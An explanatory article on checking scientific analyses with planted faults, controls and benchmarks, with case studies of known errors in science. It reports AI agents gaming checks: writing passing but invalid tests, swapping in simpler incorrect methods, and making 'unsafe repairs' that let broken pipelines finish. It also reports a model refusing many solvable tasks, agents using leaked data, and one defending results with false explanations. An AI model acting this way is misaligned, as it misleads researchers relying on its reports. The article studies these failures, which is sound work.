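Detection also varies between kinds of analysis. GLM-5.3 scored 100 out of 100 on data integrity for protein studies but 3.5 on analysing experiments that switch genes off with CRISPR. A laboratory therefore has to plant faults in the kind of analysis it plans to run. It also has to decide how to count refusals, because a checker misses any fault in an analysis it declines to review. Claude Fable 5 declined 73 of the 181 data-integrity and analysis tasks, including four that all eight other models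 solved perfectly.

### Noticing a fault without acting on it

A check prevents an error only if a person or the agent acts on the warning. Huang and colleagues found 425 evaluations in which an agent had fully recognized the problem in an analysis task. In 126 of them (30%), the agent's conclusions received only half credit because they didn't properly reflect the problem.

Results were similar for the damaged files in BioAgent Bench, where the agent noticed the damage in seven of ten tasks. With one attempt per task, the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 89%. Fa and colleagues also read the records to see what the agent did next. In three of the seven tasks, it looked for a way around the damage, for example by downloading other reference data. In another, it carried on until a later program failed, and it clearly stopped in only two.

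The kind of damage also mattered. Some files were unreadable, so the pipeline would have crashed whatever the agent did. Others loaded normally but contained implausible values. In a study of mice with Alzheimer's disease, the agent kept analyzing gene activity even though the distribution of values was obviously corrupted. A score that combines both kinds of damage will overstate how many silent errors an agent catches.

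FlowBench directly measures how an agent responds to faults. In *Can AI agents actually do bioinformatics?*, Kurjan and Cribbs describe planting faults such as an empty input file or a file that ends partway through. Some of these faults cannot be repaired, so the agent should stop and report the problem. The researchers counted how often it did, and how often it made an "unsafe repair", a change that lets the pipeline finish although the data are still invalid.

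| Model | Unsafe repairs of unfixable faults |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42% |
| o4-mini | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 50% |
| o3 | 50% |

Opus 4.7 correctly refused 75% of the time. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, but the experiment shows why a low crash rate can mislead, because an unsafe repair turns a visible failure into a silent error. In a separate part of the test, every model correctly declined to answer questions that the evidence couldn't settle, so declining an unanswerable question and stopping a broken pipeline seem to be different abilities. Kurjan and Cribbs recommend checking files with a program that runs independently of the language model, so that the agent can't approve its own repair.

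### Planted errors in economics papers

Language models can also look for errors after an analysis is finished. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) measured how well models do this in research on the effects of government policies. The two researchers run the University of Zurich project that produced the 1,000 AI-written papers mentioned above. They drew up a list of error types, the Classification of Research Errors and Defects (CRED), and tested each model's recall, which is the share of known errors it found.

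About 18 months before the paper appeared in September 2026, the first reasoning models caught around 30% of the errors. By February 2026, the best models caught five in six, and in July OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol became the first to catch 99%. The lowest price at which a model could find half the errors fell about 90-fold in a year.

The 99% recall is for papers with a single planted error, and recall falls when a paper contains several. This matters because the AI verifier found errors in all 1,000 papers, so several errors per paper may be common.

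Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott also did not measure precision, the share of reported errors that are real, for the newer model that reached 99% recall. They measured it with Codex 5.5, which had the best recall when they chose it. The models' confidence scores were too unreliable to show which papers could skip human review. The benchmark covers only the error types on its list, which the researchers expect to revise, so a model can miss every error of an unlisted type without lowering its score.

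Tests on real errors have given less encouraging results, though with older models. Brodeur and colleagues compared human-only, AI-assisted and AI-led teams that tried to reproduce published results. The AI-led teams reproduced 37% of the results and found fewer errors of every kind than the other teams. The gap between 99% and these results doesn't measure how much easier planted errors are to catch, because the models, papers and tasks all differ from those in the CRED benchmark. Testing a current model on papers with known natural errors would give a better estimate.

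### When the score itself is wrong

An agent that writes its own tests can get a perfect score without doing the work. Li and colleagues describe this happening during work on svb, a library for compressing data from nanopore machines, which read DNA by passing it through tiny pores. The agent repeatedly tried to replace the required methods with simpler, incorrect ones. It also wrote plausible-looking tests that passed but weren't valid. James Ferguson, who directed the project, caught the mistakes by reading the code after each round of changes.

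Mutation analysis can expose some of these tests, because a test that passes no matter what the code does will also pass on every mutant. Someone other than the agent should choose the mutants, because the agent could choose only those its tests catch.

A wrong script can pass a test that catches every mutant. Suppose an agent forgets to double the reading in the water pipeline, sees a result of 5 for the control, and writes a test that expects 5. Most planted changes will move the result away from 5, so the test will have a high detection rate. It will also reject the correct script, which gives 10. Mutation analysis assumes that the original script and the expected answers are right, so the answers have to come from a source independent of the script, such as the weighed sample.

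Scores for finding errors in papers can instead be too low. Abram points out that a paper may already contain a real error before anyone plants one. If a model correctly reports that error, an automated scorer that checks only for planted errors will count the report as a false alarm. Suppose a model makes 40 reports, of which 27 match planted errors. Its precision appears to be 68%. If experts find that 9 of the other 13 reports describe real errors, the correct figure is 90%. When another AI system plants the errors, someone also has to confirm that each one is an error and not an acceptable alternative.

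The grading program may also be faulty, like the strand audit that misled the agents working on HelixForge. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in the programs that graded agents' attempts to rebuild old software. Twenty-four made the grader reject good work, and two made it accept bad work. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular coding benchmark, are broken.

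*Veritas* (2026) describes an audit of the official graders for six benchmarks. It found both overly strict and overly lenient graders, but leniency was more common. An AI agent did part of the audit, so the researchers tested the agent on one grader written to be correct and another with a planted defect. They counted a defect as confirmed only after running a solution through the real grader and getting the wrong verdict.

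## Why do analyses that pass these tests still fail on real data?

An analysis can pass every check and still go wrong on real data that are noisier, larger or harder than the test data. It can also pass for a reason that applies only in the test.

### False discoveries in shuffled patient data

Biologists use the programs DESeq2 and edgeR to find genes whose activity differs between two groups of RNA samples. Both programs assume that a gene's read counts follow a negative binomial distribution, which is a standard model for counts that vary more than random sampling alone would explain. This assumption helps when each group has only two or three samples, as was usual when the programs first appeared. Researchers now also use them on hundreds of samples from different people, and the counts in those samples may not follow this distribution.

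Li, Ge and colleagues (2022), in *Exaggerated false positives by popular differential expression methods*, tested the programs on 13 datasets with 100 to 1,376 samples each. Earlier studies had also found too many false positives, but only in small simulated datasets. One dataset had 51 samples taken from melanoma patients before treatment with the drug nivolumab and 58 taken during treatment. DESeq2 reported 144 genes that differed and edgeR reported 319, but only 36 were on both lists.

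The researchers then shuffled the "before" and "during" labels 1,000 times, so that any gene a program reported was a false discovery. With the false discovery rate set to 5%, a sound program should report any genes in only about 5% of the shuffled datasets. In 85% of them, DESeq2 reported more genes than it had from the real data, and edgeR did so in 79%. edgeR also reported 194 of its original 319 genes in at least half of the shuffled datasets.

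The false discoveries looked convincing. Genes with large apparent differences in the real data were more likely to be flagged in the shuffled data, and an unusually high share of the false discoveries had immune functions, as a researcher would expect of real findings in an immunotherapy study. An agent that judged the list by whether it made biological sense might well have accepted it.

Genes that were often flagged in the shuffled data fitted the formula poorly and had outliers, which are samples with extreme counts. One extreme count can raise the average of whichever group it lands in. Li, Ge and colleagues recommended the Wilcoxon rank-sum test for large datasets because it uses only the order of the counts.

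Yang, Zhang and Chen (2024), in *Winsorization greatly reduces false positives by popular differential expression methods*, lowered any count above a gene's 93rd percentile to that percentile. This reduced the false discoveries in shuffled data by an average of 99.8% for edgeR and 98.2% for DESeq2, and brought edgeR close to the 5% target.

Outliers may be only part of the explanation. In *Response to "Neglecting normalization impact in semi-synthetic RNA-seq data simulation"*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2024) simulated more than 700 samples that followed the formula and had no outliers. Both programs still exceeded their target, perhaps because they misjudge how much each gene varies. Even a clean simulation can reveal part of the problem if it is as large as the real dataset.

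### A control that created false positives

Li, Ge and colleagues ran a second test to count missed differences as well as false discoveries. They left some clearly different genes unchanged and shuffled the counts of every other gene separately. Hejblum, Ba and colleagues (2024) showed in *Neglecting the impact of normalization in semi-synthetic RNA-seq data simulations* that this made the comparison unfair.

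The fault came from normalizing each count by its sample's total reads. A gene with 100 reads in a sample of 20 million has 5 reads per million. If shuffling moves those 100 reads to a sample of 10 million, the normalized value becomes 10 per million. If the unchanged genes give one group smaller totals than the other, the shuffled genes will seem more active in that group, although nobody planted a difference.

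Five of the methods normalized the shuffled counts, but the Wilcoxon test avoided the problem because it was run on unnormalized counts. When Hejblum and colleagues ran it on the normalized data, its false discovery rate also exceeded the target. Ge and colleagues accepted that their comparison had been biased. In a new simulation with a 5% target, the Wilcoxon test had a false discovery rate of 7.9% with normalization and 3.5% without it.

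The main finding still holds, because shuffling the labels keeps each sample's counts together. Hejblum and colleagues share the concern about DESeq2 and edgeR, but the alternative they favour is dearseq, which members of their team developed, while Ge and colleagues favour the Wilcoxon test.

An agent with a large dataset can shuffle the dataset's labels and rerun the chosen program. If the program reports genes in 15 of 20 shuffles, when about one would be expected, the researcher should distrust the original gene list, however plausible it looks.

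### The easy part of the genome

Reference samples can also be easier than real ones. Genome in a Bottle scores only its high-confidence regions, where variants tend to be easier to find. Suppose these regions contain 90% of a person's variants, and a variant caller finds 99% of those but only 60% of the rest. Its reported recall is 99%, but its recall for the whole genome is:

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 95.1%

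For a patient whose disease mutation is in a difficult region, the relevant figure is 60%.

A truth set that covers mostly the easier regions of the genome can miss many errors. In 2022 Justin Wagner and colleagues reported that version 4.2.1 of the truth set covered 92% of the reference genome for one person, HG002, excluding the sex chromosomes, up from 85% in the previous version. When they scored a set of variant calls from short reads, they found eight times as many missed variants with the new version as with the old one. The new version also covered more medically important genes, such as *PMS2*, in which inherited faults raise the risk of bowel cancer.

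Developers also tune and test their programs on the same few people. Version 4.2.1 covers only seven, and MinosAI's case study in the collection by Li and colleagues notes that few human genomes have a truth set complete enough for rigorous testing. A program can adapt to peculiarities of these genomes, or of the machines that sequenced them, and a test on the same data won't reveal it. Setting one person aside for testing helps, but six of the seven belong to two families of parents and a child, so setting aside a whole family gives a more independent test.

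### Rare cases and unchecked columns

A small test can miss a fault that affects few inputs. If a fault affects one read in a million, a test on 10,000 reads has about a 1% chance of including an affected read. A file of 186 million reads would contain about 186 affected reads.

Ewels tested RustQC, the agent-written replacement for 15 quality-control tools, on a file of that size. RustQC processed it in 15 minutes, while the original tools took more than 15 hours. Many edge cases appeared only at this scale, which helps explain why matching the originals took so much longer than writing the first version. Most of the errors were small differences in numbers or formatting, and almost none were crashes. Ewels used real data from several organisms because simulated reads rarely reproduce real patterns of error.

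Some errors in rustqc remained after release. Seqera's package page, *rustqc 0.1.0*, describes all outputs as numerically identical to those of the original tools, but Seqera's *Releases* lists two corrections to the results, made in version 0.1.1. One made a summary of read counts use gene-level statistics. The other fixed a calculation that had left out a histogram's overflow bin, which holds values beyond the histogram's range. Neither error would necessarily have made the output look strange.

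One website for RustQC reports no mismatches among more than 800,000 compared values, while Seqera's documentation describes some of the output as "identical or near-identical". Even a comparison of 800,000 values can't reveal a fault in a case it doesn't cover.

A test can also compare too few parts of the output. The agents' rewrite of the aligner STAR matched the original on five properties, such as each read's position, for more than 99.8% of 10,000 yeast reads. The team then ran it in a full RNA pipeline and found errors in columns the test hadn't compared. The rewrite had added 33 to the quality scores, which doubled the reported average. It had also dropped information about paired reads, which made later estimates of gene activity less accurate. A larger test file wouldn't have exposed these errors unless someone also compared those columns.

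Test data can also overstate a gain in speed. Suyash Shringarpure of OpenAI used GPT-5.5 to speed up hifiasm, a program that assembles genomes from long reads. The new version cut the running time by 25.1% on synthetic data (from 817 to 612 seconds), but by only 14.7% on reads from a human chromosome (from 735 to 627 seconds). It stayed accurate on the human data, where its count of overlapping reads differed from the original version's by only 43 out of 10.77 million.

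The model's early proposals depended even more on the test data. They included fewer rounds of error correction, and data structures whose fixed size suited the small development dataset. Shringarpure rewrote the instructions to prevent such shortcuts and tested later versions on data not used in development.

### Right answers for the wrong reason

A flawed method can give the right answer under the conditions of the test. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, calls this "Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism" when an agent also defends the result with a false or overly general explanation. Eulig gave agents a simulation of a light detector in ice and asked them to find out whether photon arrival times could distinguish muons from electrons.

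One measure that works is the share of photons that arrive within about a nanosecond of the first. In simulated events with particles passing 10 metres from the detector, this share averaged 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons. Claude Opus 4.6 did not find this measure in five attempts with open-ended instructions.

In three of those attempts, the agent calculated the share of photons in the first 20% to 25% of each event's own time span. At 10 metres, this share averaged 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, which separates them well. The agent concluded that electrons produce a sharper initial flash, but the nanosecond measure shows the opposite. Electron events contain more photons, so they are more likely to include a few very late ones. These late photons stretch the time span, so most of the other photons fall in its first quarter.

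At 25 metres, the agent's measure averaged 0.51 for both particles. Too few photons arrive at that distance for the nanosecond measure to be reliable in a single run either. But in a larger pooled sample, the agent's measure reversed direction, so the explanation was wrong as well as the range.

Eulig found four cases of this pattern in 20 attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 and three in eight attempts by two other models. When the instructions supplied the right formula, all five attempts used it correctly. In another five attempts, the instructions included a false statement about electrons, and the agent rejected it each time after examining the data. In one of these attempts, the agent then defended its own choice of measure with claims that its results contradicted.

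Eulig suggests testing an agent's claim under a condition the agent hasn't tried, such as a new distance. This exposes claims that are too general. If the right measure is known, recalculating it from the agent's data can expose the remaining cases. Together, the two checks flagged all seven cases, but Eulig had developed the argument from those same cases, so the detection rate on new ones may be lower.

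Checking the method as well as the answer can help, but it doesn't replace checking the answer. *BIABench* (2026), a benchmark for analysing microscope images, scores the two separately. An expert's scores for the agents' methods had almost no correlation with the accuracy of their results (−0.03). This may be partly because the method scores also cover charts and reporting, which needn't affect the final number.

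### Leaked information

In predictive modelling, a right answer often comes from leakage, where the test includes information the model won't have in real use. Suppose an agent builds a model to predict which patients will die in hospital, using only what is known when they arrive. The records of past patients include their length of stay, which nobody knows until they leave or die. A model that uses it can do well on a held-out set of past patients but can't work for someone who has just arrived.

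*LeakBench* (2026) found that the modelling agents with the highest apparent scores were the ones that failed its leakage audit. On records of 430,731 hospital admissions, agents chose length of stay, medical procedures and late laboratory results as predictors. Some of these agents were simple programs that add whichever variable most improves the score. All four language models tested also used leaking variables, whether or not their instructions stressed accuracy. In data from several hospitals, one apparent score was 0.28 with leakage and 0.14 without it, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

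An agent might also leak information by using the test patients' outcomes to choose its variables, or by leaving duplicates of test patients in the training data. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) compares how much such mistakes inflate scores.

A known-answer check can miss leakage that doesn't change the answer. *BuySideFlow* (2026) tests agents on investment questions that they must answer using only what people knew on a given date. A company may revise its reported revenue after that date. A script that always reads the latest figure breaks the rule, but it still gets the right answer for every company that never revised its figures.

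The agents gave correct results in 993 of 3,672 runs, but at least 193 of those 993 broke the rule about dates. The researchers then changed a single event in the data to make the violations affect the results. With that change, 111 of the 193 runs gave wrong results and two crashed. The other 80 still passed, so this test also missed many violations.

### Controls that resemble the real data

Making controls from real material can close part of the gap. Suppose the 10-unit control from the water example is made with pure water, but something in the river weakens the instrument's signal by 10%. A river sample that holds 7 units then reads 6.3, while the control still reads 10. If the technician adds 10 units to part of the river sample, the reading rises to 15.3. That is an increase of 9 units instead of 10, and the 1-unit shortfall exceeds the tolerance of 0.5, which reveals the interference.

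A researcher can measure the features that make the real data difficult to analyze, such as outliers, missing values and the number of samples, and build controls that share them. The controls also need testing, because changing real data can introduce new faults, as happened with the shuffled gene counts. One way to test them is to run a simple, well-understood method on them first and investigate any unexpected result.

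Several controls are also better than one. In Eulig's simulation, the agent's measure would have passed a control at 10 metres but failed one at 25 metres. Controls should cover the lowest and highest values the analysis will handle, with others in between, especially where its behaviour might change. If the water laboratory's highest control is 80 units, a program can flag a reading of 95 so that the sample is diluted and measured again.

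The final claim should stay within the tested range. "Finds 99% of variants" is more impressive than "finds 99% of single-base variants in high-confidence regions, with at least 30 reads at each position", but a doctor needs the longer version to know when the figure applies.

Within that range, a pass is still good evidence, and it helps explain a later failure by ruling out faults that would have changed the control's result. If the pure-water control reads 10 but the river sample shows an increase of only 9, the script is probably doubling the readings correctly, and the technician can look for the cause in the river water.

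## Would these checks have caught known errors in science?

A rough estimate would have caught the multiplication error in the black-plastic paper, and a test of one simulated thruster firing could have saved the Mars Climate Orbiter. The errors below came from longer analyses, and several went uncorrected for years. Most of their causes are well documented, but it is a matter of judgement which check would have exposed each error, because that depends on how the check would have been set up.

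### Mirror-image proteins

In 2001 Geoffrey Chang and a colleague at the Scripps Research Institute published the structure of MsbA, a protein that moves fatty molecules across bacterial membranes. They calculated its shape from the pattern of spots made by firing X-rays at crystals of the protein. Some spots come in pairs of nearly equal brightness, and the small difference within each pair shows which of two mirror-image structures is correct. A program written in the laboratory swapped the members of each pair, which reversed the sign of every difference, so the calculation produced the mirror image.

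Chang's group used the same program for later structures, so those structures all had the same fault. In September 2006 Roger Dawson and Kaspar Locher in Zurich published the structure of a related protein, and it looked very different from Chang's. Chang traced the discrepancy to the program, and the group retracted five papers.

The spirals in proteins nearly always wind to the right, but the first MsbA image was too blurred to show which way they wound. The group also fitted several copies of the model to the data at once, which, according to the retraction notice, gave reasonable fit statistics even for the wrong structures.

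A positive control would almost certainly have exposed the swap. The group could have processed X-ray data from lysozyme, an egg-white protein with a well-known structure, and obtained a sharp image with every spiral winding the wrong way. But the control would have passed if the group had used standard software instead of its own program, or had compared only the distances between atoms, because a mirror image has the same distances.

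Claude Opus 5 made a similar mistake in *OSWorld-Science* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents operate scientific software. While reconstructing a molecule, it inverted one stereocentre, an atom whose neighbours can have either of two mirror-image arrangements. It then converted the structure between file formats and recalculated its chemical formula and identifier. These checks agreed with one another because each step reproduced the inverted atom. Comparing the identifier with one from an independent database would have revealed the error, if the database had the molecule.

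Chang's group reused its faulty program for years, and agents can also save and reuse the tools they write. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) cites a benchmark in which 215 of 222 agent-written tools gave wrong results on every held-out input. The paper warns that checks on a task's results can miss such tools, and its pipeline tests each new analysis tool before adding it.

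### Cancer signatures with swapped labels

In 2006 Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke University reported that gene activity in a tumour could predict which chemotherapy drugs would work. They had built their predictors from laboratory-grown cancer cells labelled as sensitive or resistant to each drug. Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, of the MD Anderson Cancer Center, tried to reproduce the results from the public data and published their first objections in 2007. They found that some labels were reversed, so doctors following a predictor could give a drug to the patients least likely to benefit. Duke still began clinical trials using the predictors and didn't end them until 2010. The journal retracted the original paper in 2011.

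Testing the predictor on tumours with a known response would probably have exposed the reversal. If a predictor is right 80% of the time, reversing its labels makes it right only 20% of the time. The Duke group did report successful tests on patient samples, but Baggerly and Coombes also found wrong labels in test data. If the same mistake reverses the labels in both the training and test data, the predictor still passes. The check would therefore have needed someone outside the group to hold the correct responses and do the scoring.

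Some of the errors were not accidental, and a known-answer check offers little protection against someone who can change the answers. In 2015 the US Office of Research Integrity concluded that Potti had included false data in several papers and other documents. Potti neither admitted nor denied this.

Even a well-guarded test would have missed another of the errors. Some of the published gene lists were off by one row, so each entry named the gene next to the right one in the table. The lists matched the published figures once Baggerly and Coombes shifted them back, which suggests that the calculation used the right measurements and only the names were wrong. If so, the error would not have affected the predictions for known tumours. To test the names, an analyst could give one gene an extreme difference between sensitive and resistant cells and check that it appears on the list.

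### File order and missing rows

Chemists identify molecules partly by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which measures a number called a chemical shift for each carbon or hydrogen atom. They compare the measured shifts with calculated ones. A flexible molecule has several shapes with different shifts, so the calculation averages the shifts, weighted by how common each shape is.

In 2014 Patrick Willoughby, Thomas Hoye and a colleague published scripts for this calculation. The scripts read the shifts from one set of files and the energies, which determine the weights, from another. They matched the two sets by position, which works only if the operating system lists the files in a consistent order, and some systems don't. Suppose 90% of molecules have a shape with a shift of 170, and 10% have one with a shift of 175. The correct average is 170.5, but swapping the weights gives 174.5.

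Chemists at the University of Hawaii found the fault in 2019, when the same files gave different answers on different computers. One value was 173.2 on Windows 10 and an older macOS, 172.7 on a newer macOS, and 172.4 on Ubuntu Linux. Sorting the files by name fixed the problem.

Running the scripts on two systems would have exposed the fault with most pairings, but not with Windows 10 and the older macOS. Shuffling the list of files is a more reliable test and needs only one computer. It checks the same metamorphic relation as reordering the samples in a table of RNA counts. A positive control could easily have missed the fault. If the control were a rigid molecule, it would have only one shape, so there would be nothing to mismatch. Even if a mismatch did occur, a difference of 0.8 could fall within the tolerance for a calculated shift.

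A mistake in selecting spreadsheet rows affected one of the best-known papers in economics. In 2010 Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that advanced economies grew by an average of −0.1% a year when public debt exceeded 90% of GDP. Politicians cited the paper to argue for budget cuts. In 2013 Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, couldn't reproduce the figure and asked for the original spreadsheet. The formula for the average left out five of the 20 countries: Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin calculated an average of 2.2%.

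Comparing the number of rows in the formula with the number in the table would have caught the omission at once. So would entering a growth rate of 1,000% for each country in turn and checking that the average changed. But the omitted rows accounted for only about 0.3 of the 2.3 percentage points between the two averages. Most of the gap came from the weighting method and from leaving out some countries' early post-war years.

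The original method gave each country the same weight, however many years of high debt it had. New Zealand had one such year in the data, with growth of −7.6%, and Britain had 19 years averaging 2.4%. The two ways of averaging these countries give very different answers:

- equal weight per country = (−7.6 + 2.4) / 2 = −2.6%
- equal weight per year = (−7.6 + 19 × 2.4) / 20 = 1.9%

Reinhart and Rogoff accepted the spreadsheet error but defended their weighting. A row count can't settle that dispute, and an independent recalculation would show only how much the choice of weighting changes the result.

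### A missing group of people and a shrimp virus

Controls are less reliable when the fault affects only the case of interest. In June 2019, Xinzhu Wei and Rasmus Nielsen reported that having two copies of CCR5-Δ32, a deletion that protects people from HIV if they inherit it from both parents, raised the death rate by 21%. They used data on about 410,000 people from the UK Biobank.

They also found fewer people with two copies of the deletion than expected. If a share q of gene copies have the deletion and people inherit their two gene copies independently, a share q² of people should have the deletion in both. With q at about 11%, that is 1.2%, or roughly 5,000 of the participants. The shortage suggested that some people with two copies of the deletion had died before they could join the study.

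Wei and Nielsen used a nearby genetic marker as a stand-in for the deletion, and the chip that read this marker failed to record many people who had two copies. Other researchers soon reanalysed data from the same biobank with better measurements and found no convincing effect. The journal retracted the paper in October, four months after publishing it.

Comparing CCR5-Δ32 with variants of similar frequency but no known effect on survival would have been a useful but uncertain check. If many of those variants had shown the same shortage, there would have been good reason to suspect the chip. But if the chip had read nearly all of them correctly, CCR5-Δ32 would have stood out even more, making the false result more convincing. Sequencing the deletion in some of the same people would have tested the doubtful measurement directly.

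The cancer-microbiome paper needed several different controls. In 2020 a team led by Rob Knight, at the University of California San Diego, reported that traces of microbial DNA in tumours and blood could distinguish many types of cancer, some with nearly perfect accuracy. Abraham Gihawi, Steven Salzberg and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2023 and found two serious faults. Many of the microbial genomes in the reference database contained stretches of human DNA, so the pipeline counted human reads as bacteria. The normalization step also turned counts of zero into values that differed between cancers, which a classifier could learn. *Nature* retracted the paper in 2024, although Knight's team maintains that the main findings hold up in a reanalysis.

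One feature that helped to identify a rare adrenal cancer was a virus known from shrimp. Checking against a list of organisms that could plausibly live in people would have flagged the virus, but it would have missed human reads mislabelled as common gut bacteria.

Running human DNA without any microbes through the pipeline would have been a better test for the mislabelled reads, as long as the DNA came from a real person. The pipeline would have removed all reads simulated from the same human genome it used to filter out human DNA, and so would have passed the test.

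To catch the normalization fault, an analyst could have added an invented microbe with zero reads in every sample. Any difference between cancers in that microbe's normalized values would have to come from the software or from differences in the samples' other counts. Shuffling the cancer labels after normalization would not have revealed the fault, because it breaks the link between the cancers and their artificial values, so the classifier could no longer tell the cancers apart.

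### Repeated errors in a clinical analysis

AI agents can repeat an error so consistently that running them again gives false reassurance. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 data on 7,802 eyes treated for a common cause of sight loss. They had a published analysis and its code to compare with. The agent wrote its own plan from a set of goals and carried it out in nine runs, and followed a detailed plan in nine others. One of the 18 runs failed completely.

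One of the analyses measured how long eyes took to reach good vision. It should have included 5,978 eyes, but seven of the nine runs with the agent's own plan included only 5,794, because the agent had used a strict inequality, such as "less than" where the original code allowed "less than or equal to". The code ran without crashing, and the median time to good vision was 2.03 to 2.04 years with or without the missing eyes.

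A check on the median would therefore have missed the error. A count of the eyes would have caught it, but only with a tolerance of zero, because the 184 missing eyes are 3% of the total. In a new study, where nobody knows the right count, a researcher could instead add an invented patient whose value is exactly on the limit and check whether the script keeps it.

The detailed plan fixed the count in seven of the eight completed runs, but in all eight the agent included the number of injections in the statistical model, even though the plan excluded it and gave the reason. The main result was a hazard ratio, which here compares how quickly eyes with better and worse starting vision reached good vision. The original value was 1.434 for every five extra letters a patient could read on an eye chart. Four runs gave values between 1.22 and 1.26, and four gave about 1.43. A check with a 5% tolerance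 would have flagged the first four and passed the others. Comparing the variables in the code with those in the plan would have flagged all eight.

One run chose Python instead of R and divided the patients' follow-up into too many intervals, producing 83,088 rows instead of 35,949. This made the model look better by raising its concordance, the share of pairs of cases that it ranks in the right order, from 0.749 to 0.867. The same run reported that eyes with better starting vision kept good vision for a shorter time, which the agent called paradoxical but accepted. Checking the row count would have revealed the extra intervals, and writing down the expected direction beforehand would have flagged the reversed result.

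The comparison with the original can also raise false alarms. Five runs reported a hazard ratio of 1.075 instead of 1.434 because the agent had calculated it per letter rather than per five letters. Since 1.075⁵ is 1.436, a checker needs to convert the ratios to the same scale before comparing them. All five runs then pass, even though they left out the 184 eyes.

Wu and colleagues also found faults in the reference analysis. Some variables violated an assumption of the model, and the code did not account for patients who contributed more than one eye. A match with the original would not have revealed either problem. The agent did not test the assumption in any of its 27 original runs, but it ran diagnostics in 17 of 18 cases when the researchers later asked for them. The study covers one model and one cleaned dataset, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur elsewhere.

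### A wrong step in drug research

An agent that makes a series of decisions can base later ones on an earlier mistake. *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake* (Mukherjee, 2026), a report for BioPharma Dive, describes an AI chemistry agent that made a small mistake while checking whether a molecule had a known side effect on the liver or bile ducts, and then kept going.

Such an error can start even when the agent's tools work. As *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) points out, a tool may return a valid response that the agent then misinterprets. For example, an agent could take an empty search result to mean that a molecule is safe, when the database may just have no record of it.

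A laboratory could ask the agent about paracetamol, which is well known to damage the liver in overdose, and about an invented molecule, for which the right answer is "no record". These controls would probably catch a fault that affects every search but miss an occasional error. To catch that, a program would have to compare the molecule in each search with the one in the original question.

Planting an error can show whether the agent notices one before it affects later steps. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) put one wrong but correctly formatted value into an agent's first request to a tool and compared the final answer with that of a normal run. The test works only if the agent uses the tool. Gemini 2.0 Flash used none in 165 of the 175 runs meant to include a planted error, so its error rate hardly changed, staying above 94%. The paper warns against treating that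 as robustness.

### Why hindsight flatters the checks

Proposing the right control is easy once the error is known. Before 2006, Chang's group could have worried about damaged crystals, impure protein or a poor fit, and a control for any of these could have passed despite the error. Even the right kind of control can miss an error if it uses a rigid molecule, the wrong pair of computers or a simulated human genome. The judgements here avoid those choices because the faults are already known.

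People who work with agents now have the same difficulty. In most of the eight software projects that Li and colleagues collected, contributors focused on building tests and often had to improve them as new kinds of failure appeared.

These are also errors that somebody found, often because the result conflicted with other evidence or couldn't be reproduced. Errors that leave such signs are probably easier for a check to catch. Suppose a check can catch 50 of 100 errors, and critics discover 20 of those 50 but only 5 of the other 50. Someone who tests the check on the 25 discovered errors will conclude that it catches 80% of errors, when it catches only 50% of the full 100.

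The false positives in brain imaging are better evidence, because researchers exposed them by running a negative control. For the other cases, a fairer test would be to choose the checks first, then apply them to a mix of sound and faulty analyses without telling the people running the checks which are which.

| Error | Time before discovery | Most useful check | Verdict (a judgement) |
|---|---|---|---|
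| Mirror-image proteins | 5 years | A protein of known structure, run through the same program | Almost certainly caught |
| Reversed labels at Duke | About 1 year | Tumours of known response, scored by outsiders | Probably caught, unless the answers were also wrong |
| Shifted gene names at Duke | About 1 year | A planted gene that must appear on the list | Caught; tumours of known response would miss it |
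| NMR file order | 5 years | Shuffled files | Caught if the molecule is flexible |
| Omitted countries | 3 years | Row count | Caught, but most of the dispute would remain |
| CCR5-Δ32 and mortality | Under 4 months | A second measurement of the deletion | Probably caught; comparison variants might miss it |
| Cancer microbiome | 3 years | Human DNA without microbes, and an invented microbe with no reads | Probably caught, but only with both |
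| 184 missing eyes | Found in testing | An invented patient exactly on the limit | Caught; the median would miss it |
| Injections in the model | Found in testing | The code's variables compared with the plan | Caught; the hazard ratio would miss half |
| Drug-research agent | Not applicable | A check on every search | Uncertain; a few known molecules would miss a rare slip |

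## How do regulated laboratories organize these checks, and would that work for AI?

Laboratories that test patient samples or medicines have to choose their checks before anything goes wrong. They validate a method before using it, run controls alongside the real samples, and take proficiency tests, in which an outside body sends samples whose correct results the laboratory doesn't know.

### Validating a method before use

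Drug companies show that their product tests work by following the European Medicines Agency's *ICH Q2(R2) Guideline on validation of analytical procedures* (2023), an international standard that took effect in the European Union in June 2024. A company first writes down what the test is for and how well it must perform to pass. It then measures several aspects of that performance, mostly using materials of known content.

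| Characteristic | What it means | Typical test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How close results are to the known value | Three concentrations, three times each |
| Precision | How much repeated results vary | At least six measurements at the usual concentration, then more on other days, with other staff and equipment |
| Specificity | Whether other substances change the result | Samples with likely impurities added |
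| Detection limit | The smallest amount the method can detect | 3.3σ/S |
| Working range | The levels between which results are reliable | At least five concentrations, if the response should be a straight line |
| Robustness | Whether small changes in procedure matter | Deliberate changes to the settings |

The detection limit is 3.3σ/S, where σ can be the standard deviation of readings from a blank and S is how much the signal rises per unit of the substance. Suppose the water laboratory's blank readings have a standard deviation of 0.6, and each unit adds 20 to the signal. The detection limit is then 3.3 × 0.6 / 20, or about 0.1 units. For the smallest amount the method can measure reliably, the guideline replaces 3.3 with 10, which gives 0.3 units.

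A laboratory could put an AI agent through similar tests. Repeated runs on the same data would measure its precision, and rewording its instructions would test its robustness. The agents in Liu's forecasting experiment would have done badly on the robustness test, because changing one sentence about earlier research greatly changed their conclusions.

### Rejecting a run

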